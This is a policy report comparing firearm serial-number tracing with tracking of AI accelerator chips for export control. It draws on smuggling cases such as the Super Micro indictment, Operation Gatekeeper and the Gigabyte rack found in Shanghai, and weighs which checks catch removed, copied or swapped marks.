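| Removal | None | Nothing stays | 1001 is missing from the data center's list |
| Copying | 1001 | 1001, on an older accelerator or a dummy | 1001 in two places, if both holders report |
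| Swapping | None, or the other object's number | 1001, on an older accelerator or a dummy | 1001 once, where it should be |

Searching the lists for duplicates reveals a copied number only if the holders of both objects report them. If the real 1001 is running in an undeclared data center in China, a chip registry has only the Malaysian entry, just as it would after a swap. The search would find a duplicate if, for example, a smuggler sold a stolen accelerator to an honest company under 1001's number. Even then, someone would have to examine both objects to find out which is the real 1001, and the cause may be a typing mistake.

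A smuggler who removes a mark can replace it with an invented number and put the same number on the packing list. A customs officer who compares the two will find that they match, and only the maker's records would show that no accelerator ever had that number.

### Guns with the number filed off

Removing the serial number is the familiar fraud with guns, since a criminal usually wants only to stop the police from tracing the weapon and gains little by making it pass for another. American trace figures give a rough idea of how common this is. In 2021, 8.5 percent of ATF's trace requests failed because the gun was badly described, and filed-off numbers presumably caused only some of those failures. Guns with filed-off numbers could make up a larger share of recovered guns than of trace requests, because police have little reason to request a trace of a gun that shows no number.

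US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a gun with a removed, obliterated or altered serial number, if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove who tampered with the number. The UN Firearms Protocol requires its parties to criminalize falsifying or illicitly removing a gun's marks.

Filing off a serial number often fails to destroy it. When a factory stamps a digit, the steel die also deforms the metal's crystals below the bottom of the visible digit. US rules require serial numbers to be at least 0.003 inches (about 0.08 millimetres) deep. Filing away that much metal leaves a smooth surface, but the strained metal underneath still has the shape of the digits.

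To recover the number, an examiner polishes the area and swabs it with an acid solution, which dissolves the strained metal at a different rate from the metal around it. The digits can then reappear as faint differences in shade, sometimes only briefly, so the examiner photographs them as they appear. If the part is steel, the examiner can magnetize it before using acid and apply fine iron particles, which gather where the strain has disturbed the magnetic field. The magnetic method does not damage the metal, so the examiner can still try acid if it fails.

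The chance of recovering a removed serial number depends mainly on how much metal the criminal took off. Deep grinding or drilling removes the strained metal beneath the digits along with the digits themselves, and the heat of a welding torch can erase the strain. Engraving generally leaves less strain to detect than stamping does, because it cuts metal away instead of pressing it down. One laboratory's success rate is therefore a poor guide to another's unless both received similar guns with similar damage.

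Even a partly restored serial number can help. If an examiner recovers six of a pistol's eight digits, only 100 numbers are possible, and the maker can rule out any that it never used or that belong to other models. If record-holders had also reconciled their lists, police could start with the pistols already known to be missing.

Etching cannot recover a serial number from an accelerator's printed label once the label is peeled off, because the label leaves no mark underneath. But peeling it off does not affect the number fused into the die or the device identity key, so the closest equivalent to restoring the mark is to switch the accelerator on and check those identifiers.

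### Counterfeit chips

Remarking is also an old fraud in electronics, and US officials have investigated it at length. The Commerce Department surveyed 387 companies and organizations in the defence supply chain and reported in 2010 that 39 percent had come across counterfeit electronics. The incidents they reported rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008, though some of that increase may have come from closer checking. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. It traced more than 100 of the cases back through the sellers, and over 70 percent led to China.

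The same year, the Government Accountability Office published the results of a small undercover test. Its investigators bought 16 parts from sellers on internet trading platforms, and none was genuine. Four of the orders were for part numbers the investigators had made up, and sellers filled those too.

Counterfeiters typically pull old chips off discarded circuit boards, sand away the printing, coat the surface with black resin and print a new part number and date on it. Laboratory technicians first look under a microscope for sanding scratches and for small moulded hollows filled with resin. They then wipe the surface with solvent to see whether a coating comes off. X-rays show whether chips supposedly from one batch have the same die and internal wiring. Technicians can also dissolve the package of a sample chip and read the maker's marks on the die, which the counterfeiter could not reach.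 This destroys the chip, so it is a poor way to check an accelerator that costs thousands of dollars.

These counts don't measure how often anyone fakes the identity of an individual chip, because most of the parts were ordinary components that shared their printed part numbers and date codes with thousands of others. The counterfeiters wanted worn or inferior parts to pass for better ones, whereas someone smuggling accelerators through customs wants an expensive product to pass for an unremarkable one. If an inspector later asks to see servers that are already gone, the smuggler could use a counterfeiter's skills to make other hardware pass for them.

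### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the company, but *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that Super Micro is the company involved and says it is not a defendant.

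The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. In the alleged scheme, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers travelled from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

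The $2.5 billion figure is the value of everything Company-1 bought, though news reports often treat all of it as diverted. The only amount the Justice Department says went to China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. The Wire China, a news magazine, cites court documents in a different case about an order of 300 boards, each with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, for $55.6 million, or about $185,000 a board. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,750 boards. A complete server costs more than its board, so the number of servers was probably smaller.

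As Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was buying.

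Prosecutors say the conspirators also set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, for auditors to see at the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were placed in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked dummies and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes, and security cameras recorded the work.

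Reports differ on where the stickers came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting on the indictment in March, wrote that the stickers came off the real machines. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives the same account. Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that they came off real shipping documents. The Justice Department says only, in its release, that the two men removed and attached stickers.

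If the stickers on the dummies came from the real servers, this was a swap, and the servers in China have no labels. If somebody printed duplicates, it was copying, and the servers in China may still have the same numbers as the dummies, so an investigator could expose the fraud with a photograph of one label there. The real servers had already left when the cameras recorded Sun, so anyone who took stickers from them must have done it earlier. Sun may instead have been changing the numbers on dummies left over from August so that they could stand in for a different batch.

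In any of these cases, an inspector who compared every sticker with the manufacturer's shipping list could have found that they all matched. The importer's list would presumably have matched too, because the real servers reached Company-1 before they went on to China.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The fourth, which concerns obstruction of justice, was not among the charges announced in March. Sun has admitted taking part in the smuggling conspiracy, but news reports of the plea don't say whether he admitted moving the labels, so that claim should still count as an allegation.

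Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was still a fugitive in October. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Tom's Hardware gave the start date as 2 November. If the trial goes ahead, it may establish where the stickers came from.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced another relabelling case, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025, three months before the Super Micro indictment. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia GPUs and other equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried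 to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. The relabelling charges are against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and are only allegations.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in the case against Yuan, describes how two men relabelled Nvidia baseboards, the boards that hold several GPUs, in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent spent about an hour there on 12 May 2025 while the men unpacked the boards and stuck printed labels over Nvidia's product codes. The labels had barcodes and the brand name SANDKYAN, apparently an invented company. One of the men told the agent this was for "export purposes". The next day the boxes also had new labels, with new serial numbers, that described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

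Here the original mark was removed and replaced with an invented one, since the baseboards only had to look like parts that could be exported without a licence, not like particular other baseboards. Export filings for earlier shipments, which Fox links to the same network, also described the goods as adapters and left the export-control category blank.

The altered labels hampered the investigators. BIS detained about $30.3 million worth of equipment at that site and identified 91 baseboards as H200s and 20 as A100s. It listed another 23, about one in six of the loose baseboards, as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". Someone who connected them to a suitable server could probably have identified them in minutes, because changing a label doesn't change what the hardware reports.

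The buyers did not rely on the labels either. They believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered him $1 million to return them. Before paying, they sent six inspectors, whom Yuan had allegedly helped organize, with an inventory and photographs of the relabeled baseboards. The inspectors opened every box and checked the contents.

Yuan allegedly also directed the handling of a separate batch of 85 A100 GPUs at his company's office in Virginia. An employee there who was cooperating with the agents removed the Nvidia labels and handed them over. He did not attach false ones because, by his account, Yuan thought they would look suspicious. But by the time agents found the pallet in another New Jersey warehouse, someone had labelled it "Contactor controllers". On 10 June 2025 they opened all 26 boxes and found the 85 GPUs.

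Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle, but charged neither with removing labels. A gun with a filed-off number is suspicious in itself and can be the basis for a prosecution. An accelerator without a label may have lost it in an ordinary repair, so a similar rule for a chip registry would have to specify who may remove a label and how to report the removal.

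### Which check catches which fraud?

| Check | Removed mark | Copied mark | Swapped mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | Catches a blank, but misses an invented number unless someone asks the maker | Misses it | Misses it |
| Searching all lists for duplicates | Misses it, though comparing the lists shows that the number has gone | Catches it if both holders report | Misses it |
| Attestation of a powered chip | Identifies the chip without its label | Shows that the key and the label disagree | Shows the same, and a dummy cannot answer at all |
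| Opening the chassis | May reveal other numbers inside | Catches a dummy or the wrong model | Catches a dummy or the wrong model |

Attestation, in which a chip signs a challenge with its secret key, is the only check in the table that tests the chip's own identity. It would have been a good test of Company-1's servers, which allegedly contained H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, all of which support it. But a chip can't sign anything while its server is switched off in storage, and a company can truthfully say that its data center isn't ready yet. An eight-GPU server also needs a heavier power supply than most warehouses have, so inspectors would have to bring one or have a few servers moved. They might have to rely on the serial numbers that the hardware reports for the A100s in Operation Gatekeeper, which are older than any generation that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers.

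Opening the chassis is a cruder check, but it works without power. The inspector can see whether the accelerators are there and read the number on each one. To pass, a dummy would need convincing parts inside and matching labels on all eight accelerators as well as the case. An older but genuine accelerator with a copied label is harder to spot this way than a dummy, especially if it is the same model.

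Inspectors don't have to open or switch on every server, as long as they choose the servers themselves. If a share *p* of the servers are dummies, the chance that a random sample of *n* servers includes at least one dummy is:

chance of finding a dummy = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An inspector needs to sample 29 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding a dummy if one in ten is fake, and 299 if one in a hundred is. In the warehouse that prosecutors describe, the real servers were already gone, so opening one box and trying to start the machine would probably have been enough.

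Checking a sample of servers doesn't help if the auditor is working with the smuggler, which is presumably why Chang allegedly wanted a "friendly" auditor. Such an auditor could report having opened 29 servers without touching one. With attestation, the signed answers can go straight to a verifier in another country, who doesn't have to trust the auditor. The verifier would still have to time the replies, in case someone in the warehouse relayed the challenges to the real servers in China.

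## Where does the trail from chip maker to data center break?

The trail usually breaks after the server maker ships the finished server. Until then, the companies that handle an accelerator have commercial reasons to record its serial number, and they know who gets it next. After that, it may pass through distributors and resellers that record only how many servers they sold, and the buyer may be a front for somebody else.

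### From wafer to server room

Accelerator 1001 starts as part of a silicon wafer in a foundry, most likely one of TSMC's in Taiwan. The foundry records the wafer's production lot and each die's position on the wafer. A packaging plant joins the dies to their memory, and a contract manufacturer mounts the package on a module and tests it. Nvidia, the chip's designer, directs all this work, although its staff may never touch the chip. A company such as Gigabyte, Dell or Super Micro then builds 1001 into a server.

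These companies keep unit-level records because they need them. If a batch of accelerators fails, Nvidia wants to know which wafers they came from, and a server maker has to know whether a returned module is still under warranty. Practice varies between firms, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Handover | Identifier recorded | Who keeps the record | Is the next party known? | What the law requires |
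|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packaging plant | Wafer lot and position of the die | Foundry and chip designer | Yes | Nothing about individual dies |
| Packaging plant to contract manufacturer | Number fused into the die | Chip designer | Yes | Nothing about individual chips |
| Contract manufacturer to server maker | Accelerator's serial number | Chip designer and contract manufacturer | Yes | Transaction records, and an export licence for some destinations |
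| Server maker to distributor | Server or rack number, linked to the accelerators inside | Server maker | Yes, often with a named end user | The same |
| Distributor to reseller | Server number, or only a quantity | Both companies | The reseller is, but the end user is only a claim | The same, if the goods cross a border |
| Reseller to data center | Server number, or only a quantity | Reseller, while it exists | A name, possibly a front | The same, if the goods cross a border |
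| Data center to the next holder | Whatever is in the operator's inventory | Operator | Only to the operator | The same, if the goods cross a border |

A distributor sells sealed boxes and has no reason to open them, so it never sees the number 1001. At best it copies the server's number from the box. Anyone who wants to find chip 1001 has to ask the server maker which server it went into, then ask each trader in turn what happened to that server.

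Export law applies to transactions and generally doesn't require invoices to list serial numbers. US rules still apply to restricted accelerators abroad, so a Malaysian reseller also needs a US licence to send one to China, but BIS can enforce this only if it finds out about the sale.

### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, reporters traced an Nvidia server rack through a bank loan. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project, had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, with computer hardware as security. The bank's filings with Chinese regulators listed the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators. Shipping one to China requires a US licence.

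Bloomberg published the finding on 27 November in a report that The Straits Times also ran, as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Its reporters had typed the number into a public warranty database, which listed Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the rack. When they asked Gigabyte who had bought it and when, the company declined to answer, citing company policy.

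Three days later, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu told a press conference that the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte could not explain how the equipment had reached Shanghai, where it was never supposed to go, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. The company believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments. No US official or Taiwanese investigator had contacted Gigabyte.

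ATF traces a pistol the same way, except for the loan filing. Gigabyte's records were good enough to find one sale from about a year earlier, but it had no duty to tell a news agency anything. An American gun maker would have had to answer the police within 24 hours.

The trace is good evidence that someone diverted the rack after Gigabyte shipped it to Malaysia, but it doesn't show whether the customer sold the rack, was a front from the start, or lost it to somebody else. Gigabyte has not named the customer, and TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), from 1 December, doesn't either. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) says the shipment had a licence, but the Reuters account doesn't mention one. If there was a licence, some government probably has the customer's name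 on file.

The number in the filing also belonged to the rack, so it doesn't show that all 72 original accelerators are still inside. Reuters refers to "serial numbers" and "servers", whereas Bloomberg describes one number for one rack. Both may be right, because a rack like this contains many smaller servers with their own numbers, but it is unclear how many numbers Gigabyte checked. The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is a document, though a borrower is unlikely to have invented a number that matches a real Gigabyte rack, and a bank has good reason to check that its collateral exists.

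The trace depended on luck. Another company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips in its financing documents. The documents gave a model name with a Gigabyte prefix but no serial numbers, so the reporters could not trace the servers any further. At eight accelerators per server, they would hold 256 accelerators, compared with 72 in the rack the reporters traced.

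Lenders have their own reason to ask for serial numbers, because without them a borrower could pledge the same machine to two banks. In Chinese central bank records, Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in financing by companies linked to Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive). She founded Megaspeed, which is under investigation in the United States and Singapore. China's loan filings may therefore be the best list outsiders have of where the equipment ends up, at least until borrowers start omitting serial numbers.

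### A false end user

In the Taiwanese case of August 2026, prosecutors say the records named a false end user. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports the allegation that paperwork said the 130 servers would stay in Taiwan when the plan was to deliver them to Chinese customers. Eight of the nine defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust. The ninth is accused separately of siphoning money from a distributor.

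Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the routes:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Straight to China | 16 |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan, declared for Japan | 56 |

Nvidia's sales rules should have made this difficult. According to the prosecutors' document, every sale of high-end AI servers is strictly reviewed, and company staff must visit any customer who orders more than eight servers. But one of the accused is an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the "key figure" in authorizing the release of the chips. Two others worked for Super Micro, which says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests. Some defendants allegedly also created fake websites and set up a company in Japan. Tom's Hardware reports that the scheme used a Taiwanese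 server trader that was already an approved GPU buyer.

In the American gun trade, the same trick is called a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who can't legally buy one. The dealer's form is complete and has the right serial number, but it names the wrong buyer. A gun trace at least gives the police a real person to question. A trace of these servers would have led to a company whose records listed them as still in Taiwan, and investigators would then have had to ask to see the servers.

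A buyer could also exploit the eight-server threshold by splitting an order for 130 servers into 17 orders of eight or fewer, which wouldn't trigger a visit unless somebody added them up. Neither AP nor Stan suggests that this happened here. If it did, lists of serial numbers from the claimed end site would still have exposed the scheme, because none of the 74 servers could have reported its serial number from there.

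### "Computer components"

Smugglers can also leave the buyer's name off the paperwork and lie about the goods. On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, which were listed in the paperwork as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) puts their value at 52.9 million ringgit, or nearly 13 million US dollars.

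On 15 October officers at the same airport found another 30 servers, described as "electronic components". Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* values them at 49.5 million ringgit and says officials suspect the network behind the June shipment. Each server was worth more than twice as much as those in the June shipment, so they probably contained newer chips. Customs has linked at least five cases to the network. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* notes that the public still doesn't know the October shipment's chip type, country of manufacture, destination or recipient.

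Malaysian law relies on the people moving the goods to report their own suspicions. Bernama's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) says that anyone who exports or tranships advanced AI chips must notify the government 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may go to a restricted use. Officials said that re-exporting the servers also required a permit. A smuggler who declares the servers as components avoids both requirements unless someone inspects the shipment.

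False descriptions also defeat any comparison of the exporter's and importer's lists. Even if the exporter's list shows 72 AI servers, there may be no importer's list to compare it with, because goods passing through a free trade zone often don't count as imports. If the declaration had to include serial numbers, a customs computer could look them up and flag the "components" as restricted accelerators. A smuggler would have to leave the field blank or invent numbers, and either would at least give officers a reason to open the box.

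Customs now holds 102 servers from the two seizures and could presumably trace them as Gigabyte traced the rack. In June the airport's customs director declined to say where the servers came from or where the chips were made, according to CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid* (2026).

Price can reveal a false description even without a serial number. Bloomberg examined trade data showing that Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The form described the goods as "storage chassis", the metal housings for storage servers, at $264,108 each, which works out to about 42 units. No storage housing costs that much, but a server with eight Hopper chips does. The form also listed the customs code for computing servers, yet the goods went through.

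### Onward sale

In the most common kind of diversion, as in CNAS's example of the Malaysian shell company, every document may be accurate when it is signed. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the shell company typically disappears after the accelerators are relabeled and shipped to China. He says the quantities range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at once.

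US investigators suspect something similar, on a much larger scale, at Megaspeed, which rents out AI computing power and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has charged it. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) recounts the investigation to correct what the departments called inaccurate information. According to Business Today's summary of the statement, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its "direct or indirect" sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's site with Singaporean police.

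Megaspeed could buy Nvidia hardware indirectly. Its Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a unit of Gigabyte, according to trade data that Reuters reviewed. Some of this hardware seems to have arrived after Nvidia's own ban, although Reuters doesn't say which products were involved. A chip designer that stops selling to a customer can't stop a server maker or reseller from supplying that customer unless it knows where every server is going.

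The totals don't agree either. EconoTimes reports that customs data shows Megaspeed importing more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to late 2025, while Nvidia's records list roughly 86,000. EconoTimes gives no details of either count, so the gap of about 50,000 could come from purchases through other companies, different cut-off dates or different definitions of a GPU. As with a mismatch in the UN Register, investigators can't tell from the gap which items to look for. Nvidia says its checks found no sign of diversion.

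On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The official reason, quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, was a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. That is a prediction, not a finding that diversion took place. One of the seven is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

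Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will have almost no effect because Commerce left out an extra designation that covers goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made, and BIS will now reject by default any licence application from Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware seems right about the most powerful chips. But because the list names companies, it does nothing about accelerators that have already moved elsewhere, and a new company can buy the next batch until somebody links it to Megaspeed.

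Cooperation between governments may have failed too. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Singapore asked the United States for help tracing server shipments and that two unnamed sources called the cooperation limited. RedState is a partisan site, so this needs confirmation. If true, the United States was slow to help trace its own technology, and Singapore had no instrument like the ITI to cite in reply.

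### Trackers in the boxes

US agents have sometimes worked around missing records by tracking the shipments themselves. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarizes a Reuters investigation which found that American authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. They usually put the trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Some trackers were as big as a smartphone, and some shipments contained several. The agents wanted to build cases against people they already suspected. Reuters could date only one instance, to 2024, and its sources did not say which routes the agents watched.

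A tracker can reveal a shipment's route between two handovers, which a list of serial numbers can't. If a shipment for Malaysia arrives in Shenzhen, investigators learn about it immediately instead of waiting for a loan document or a careless data center to reveal it. But a tracker in the packaging gets left behind if someone repacks the servers. In the Super Micro case, the alleged smugglers had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes. A tracker inside the server is harder to find, but its battery eventually runs down and a technician may notice it.

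Agents also have to choose which shipments to watch, because they can't hide a phone-sized tracker in every server and customers would object if they tried. Trackers work best together with serial numbers. The tracker shows that a shipment went to the wrong place, and the maker's records show what was in it and who bought it.

### Repairs, resale and scrap

Most breaks in the records probably involve no crime. When accelerator 1001 fails, the operator sends it back to the supplier and receives a replacement. The repair depot may be in another country, in which case 1001 crosses a border, perhaps listed only as "defective part". The depot may repair 1001 and send it to a different customer as a spare. If the depot moves the packaged chip to a new board, the serial number on the board changes while the number in the die stays the same.

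Some repairs change many of a server's serial numbers at once. If one accelerator fails and a technician replaces the whole baseboard, the technician also removes seven working ones. Large data centers also keep spares that aren't part of any server.

Suppose a data center has 100,000 accelerators and replaces 3 percent of them a year. That makes 3,000 legitimate changes, or about eight a day, and an operator could hide 50 stolen accelerators among these by reporting them as failures. The supplier is probably best placed to catch this, because it should receive one failed accelerator for each replacement it sends and can check whether any are missing. This check doesn't work when the supplier lets customers keep or discard failed parts.

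Resale breaks the records more completely. Operators replace their accelerators after some years and sell the old ones, often to traders who buy mixed lots and take servers apart. A bank can also seize accelerators from a bankrupt company and auction them. By then the five-year retention period for the original export records may be over. Old accelerators can still be valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

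Scrapping is the easiest break to fake. An operator can report that it has destroyed accelerator 1001 and then sell it, and if nobody saw the destruction, the record looks the same as it would if the report were true. A recycler's certificate helps only if the recycler read each serial number, and a recycler that weighs old boards by the pallet has no reason to. Since the die contains the accelerator's permanent number and its secret key, a registry would have to require someone to break the die itself. The maker could also revoke the certificate of every accelerator reported as scrap. This would not stop the accelerator from working, but a verifier would recognize it if it answered a challenge.

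### Dealers, brokers and resellers

The arms trade has two kinds of middlemen that resemble chip resellers. A licensed gun dealer buys guns and sells them from its own stock. An arms broker arranges a sale between two other parties and may never own or see the weapons. US law requires brokers to register with the State Department, get approval for many of their deals and report on them every year. The European Union requires its members to license brokering between countries outside the EU. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must also regulate brokers, but they can choose how.

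| Duty under US law | Licensed gun dealer | Registered arms broker | AI chip reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get permission to be in the business | Yes, a federal licence | Yes, registration | No |
| Get permission for particular deals | Mostly for exports | Yes, for many | Only for some exports and re-exports |
| Record each item's serial number | Yes | Not in general | No |
| Keep records | Until the business closes | Five years | Five years, for exports and re-exports |
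| Answer official questions | Within 24 hours for a trace | Yes, without a similar deadline | Yes, but hard to enforce abroad |
| Report thefts and losses | Within 48 hours | Not in general | No |
| Hand over records on closing | Yes | No | No |

A chip reseller's duties are therefore closest to an arms broker's, except that the reseller doesn't have to register. This is a poor fit, because most chip resellers take delivery of the chips, as gun dealers do of guns, and could easily record the serial numbers. New US licensing rules of November 2026 will put more sales in Southeast Asia under BIS review, but they too apply to the transaction and don't require resellers to be licensed.

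A licence to trade would not have prevented every case here. The trader in the Taiwanese case allegedly had approved status already, and according to Bloomberg, Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation. Requiring traders to record each item, as gun dealers must, would have done more, because an inspector could then compare the stock with the records. Requiring them to answer trace requests within 24 hours would also help, since the Gigabyte trace still lacks the Malaysian customer's name.

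The United States can't license a shop in Malaysia as it does one in Ohio, but it could require American exporters to sell only to resellers that accept the same duties by contract. Gigabyte already makes its customers promise in writing not to divert servers, and tells them not to rent the computing power to Chinese-backed companies. But such a promise binds only the customer that signs it, and anyone who bought the rack from Gigabyte's customer may not have signed anything.

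## Which guns and chips never enter the records?

Serial-number records leave out guns that people make at home, and a chip registry could leave out AI accelerators that a country builds for itself. Comparing records can't reveal a gun or chip that appears in none of them. American police reported about 27,500 suspected home-made guns in 2023, and ATF can almost never name a buyer for one. The largest unlisted supply of accelerators is probably China's own production, which some analysts estimate at hundreds of thousands a year.

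### How people make an unmarked gun

A privately made firearm, or "ghost gun", is made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, usually without a serial number. US law treats the frame or receiver as the firearm, so the factory marks that part and the dealer records it. Buyers can generally get the barrel, slide and trigger without paperwork, so anyone who can obtain an unmarked frame can build an unrecorded gun.

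One way to get a gun that never enters the records is to buy an almost finished frame and drill the last few holes and cavities at home. Some sellers package the frame with all the other parts as a "buy-build-shoot" kit. In a report on the gun trade, ATF (2022) found that most companies selling such products had no federal licence and put no serial numbers on the frames.

Someone with a 3D printer doesn't need to buy a frame. In November 2021, agents searched the Wisconsin basement of a convicted felon who had been trading home-made guns for methamphetamine. They found several printers, memory cards with gun designs, and a working .22 calibre pistol made of plastic. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that the agency then passed the pistol through an approved metal detector without setting it off.

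According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), ATF tells people that they may make detectable guns for personal use and usually don't have to put serial numbers on them, unless they are in the business of making guns.

### How many police find

ATF asks police to report home-made guns through the tracing system even though a trace will usually fail. It calls each report a "trace", but most of these reports only record that police found the gun. The counts also include conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. The last column below excludes them.

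| Year | Suspected privately made firearms reported | Of which conversion devices | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | No figure | No figure |
| 2018 | 2,648 | No figure | No figure |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The 2023 total equals about 4 percent of the 654,064 trace requests ATF received that year. Some of the growth since 2017 comes from police learning to recognize and report these guns. ATF also thinks police have many more that they never submitted. Nobody knows how many exist, because their makers keep no records.

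USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019* reports that the government traced about 1 percent of the privately made firearms submitted in 2017–2021 to a buyer. The rate for all crime guns in those years was 77 percent, according to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*. Tracing therefore almost always fails for guns made outside the licensed system, however well licensed companies keep their records.

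### The 2022 rule

ATF responded by requiring records from an earlier stage of manufacture. Its rule, in force since 24 August 2022, counts a partly complete frame or receiver as a firearm if someone could "readily" finish it, and covers many kits for the same reason. Sellers of these products must hold a federal licence, mark the products with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. A dealer who takes a home-made gun into stock must also give it a serial number, so some guns that began outside the records enter them later.

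Gun-rights groups and manufacturers challenged the rule, arguing that ATF had exceeded its powers under the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by 7 votes to 2 on 26 March 2025 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion held that the Act covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Court left room for later challenges over particular products and did not consider whether the rule violates the Constitution.

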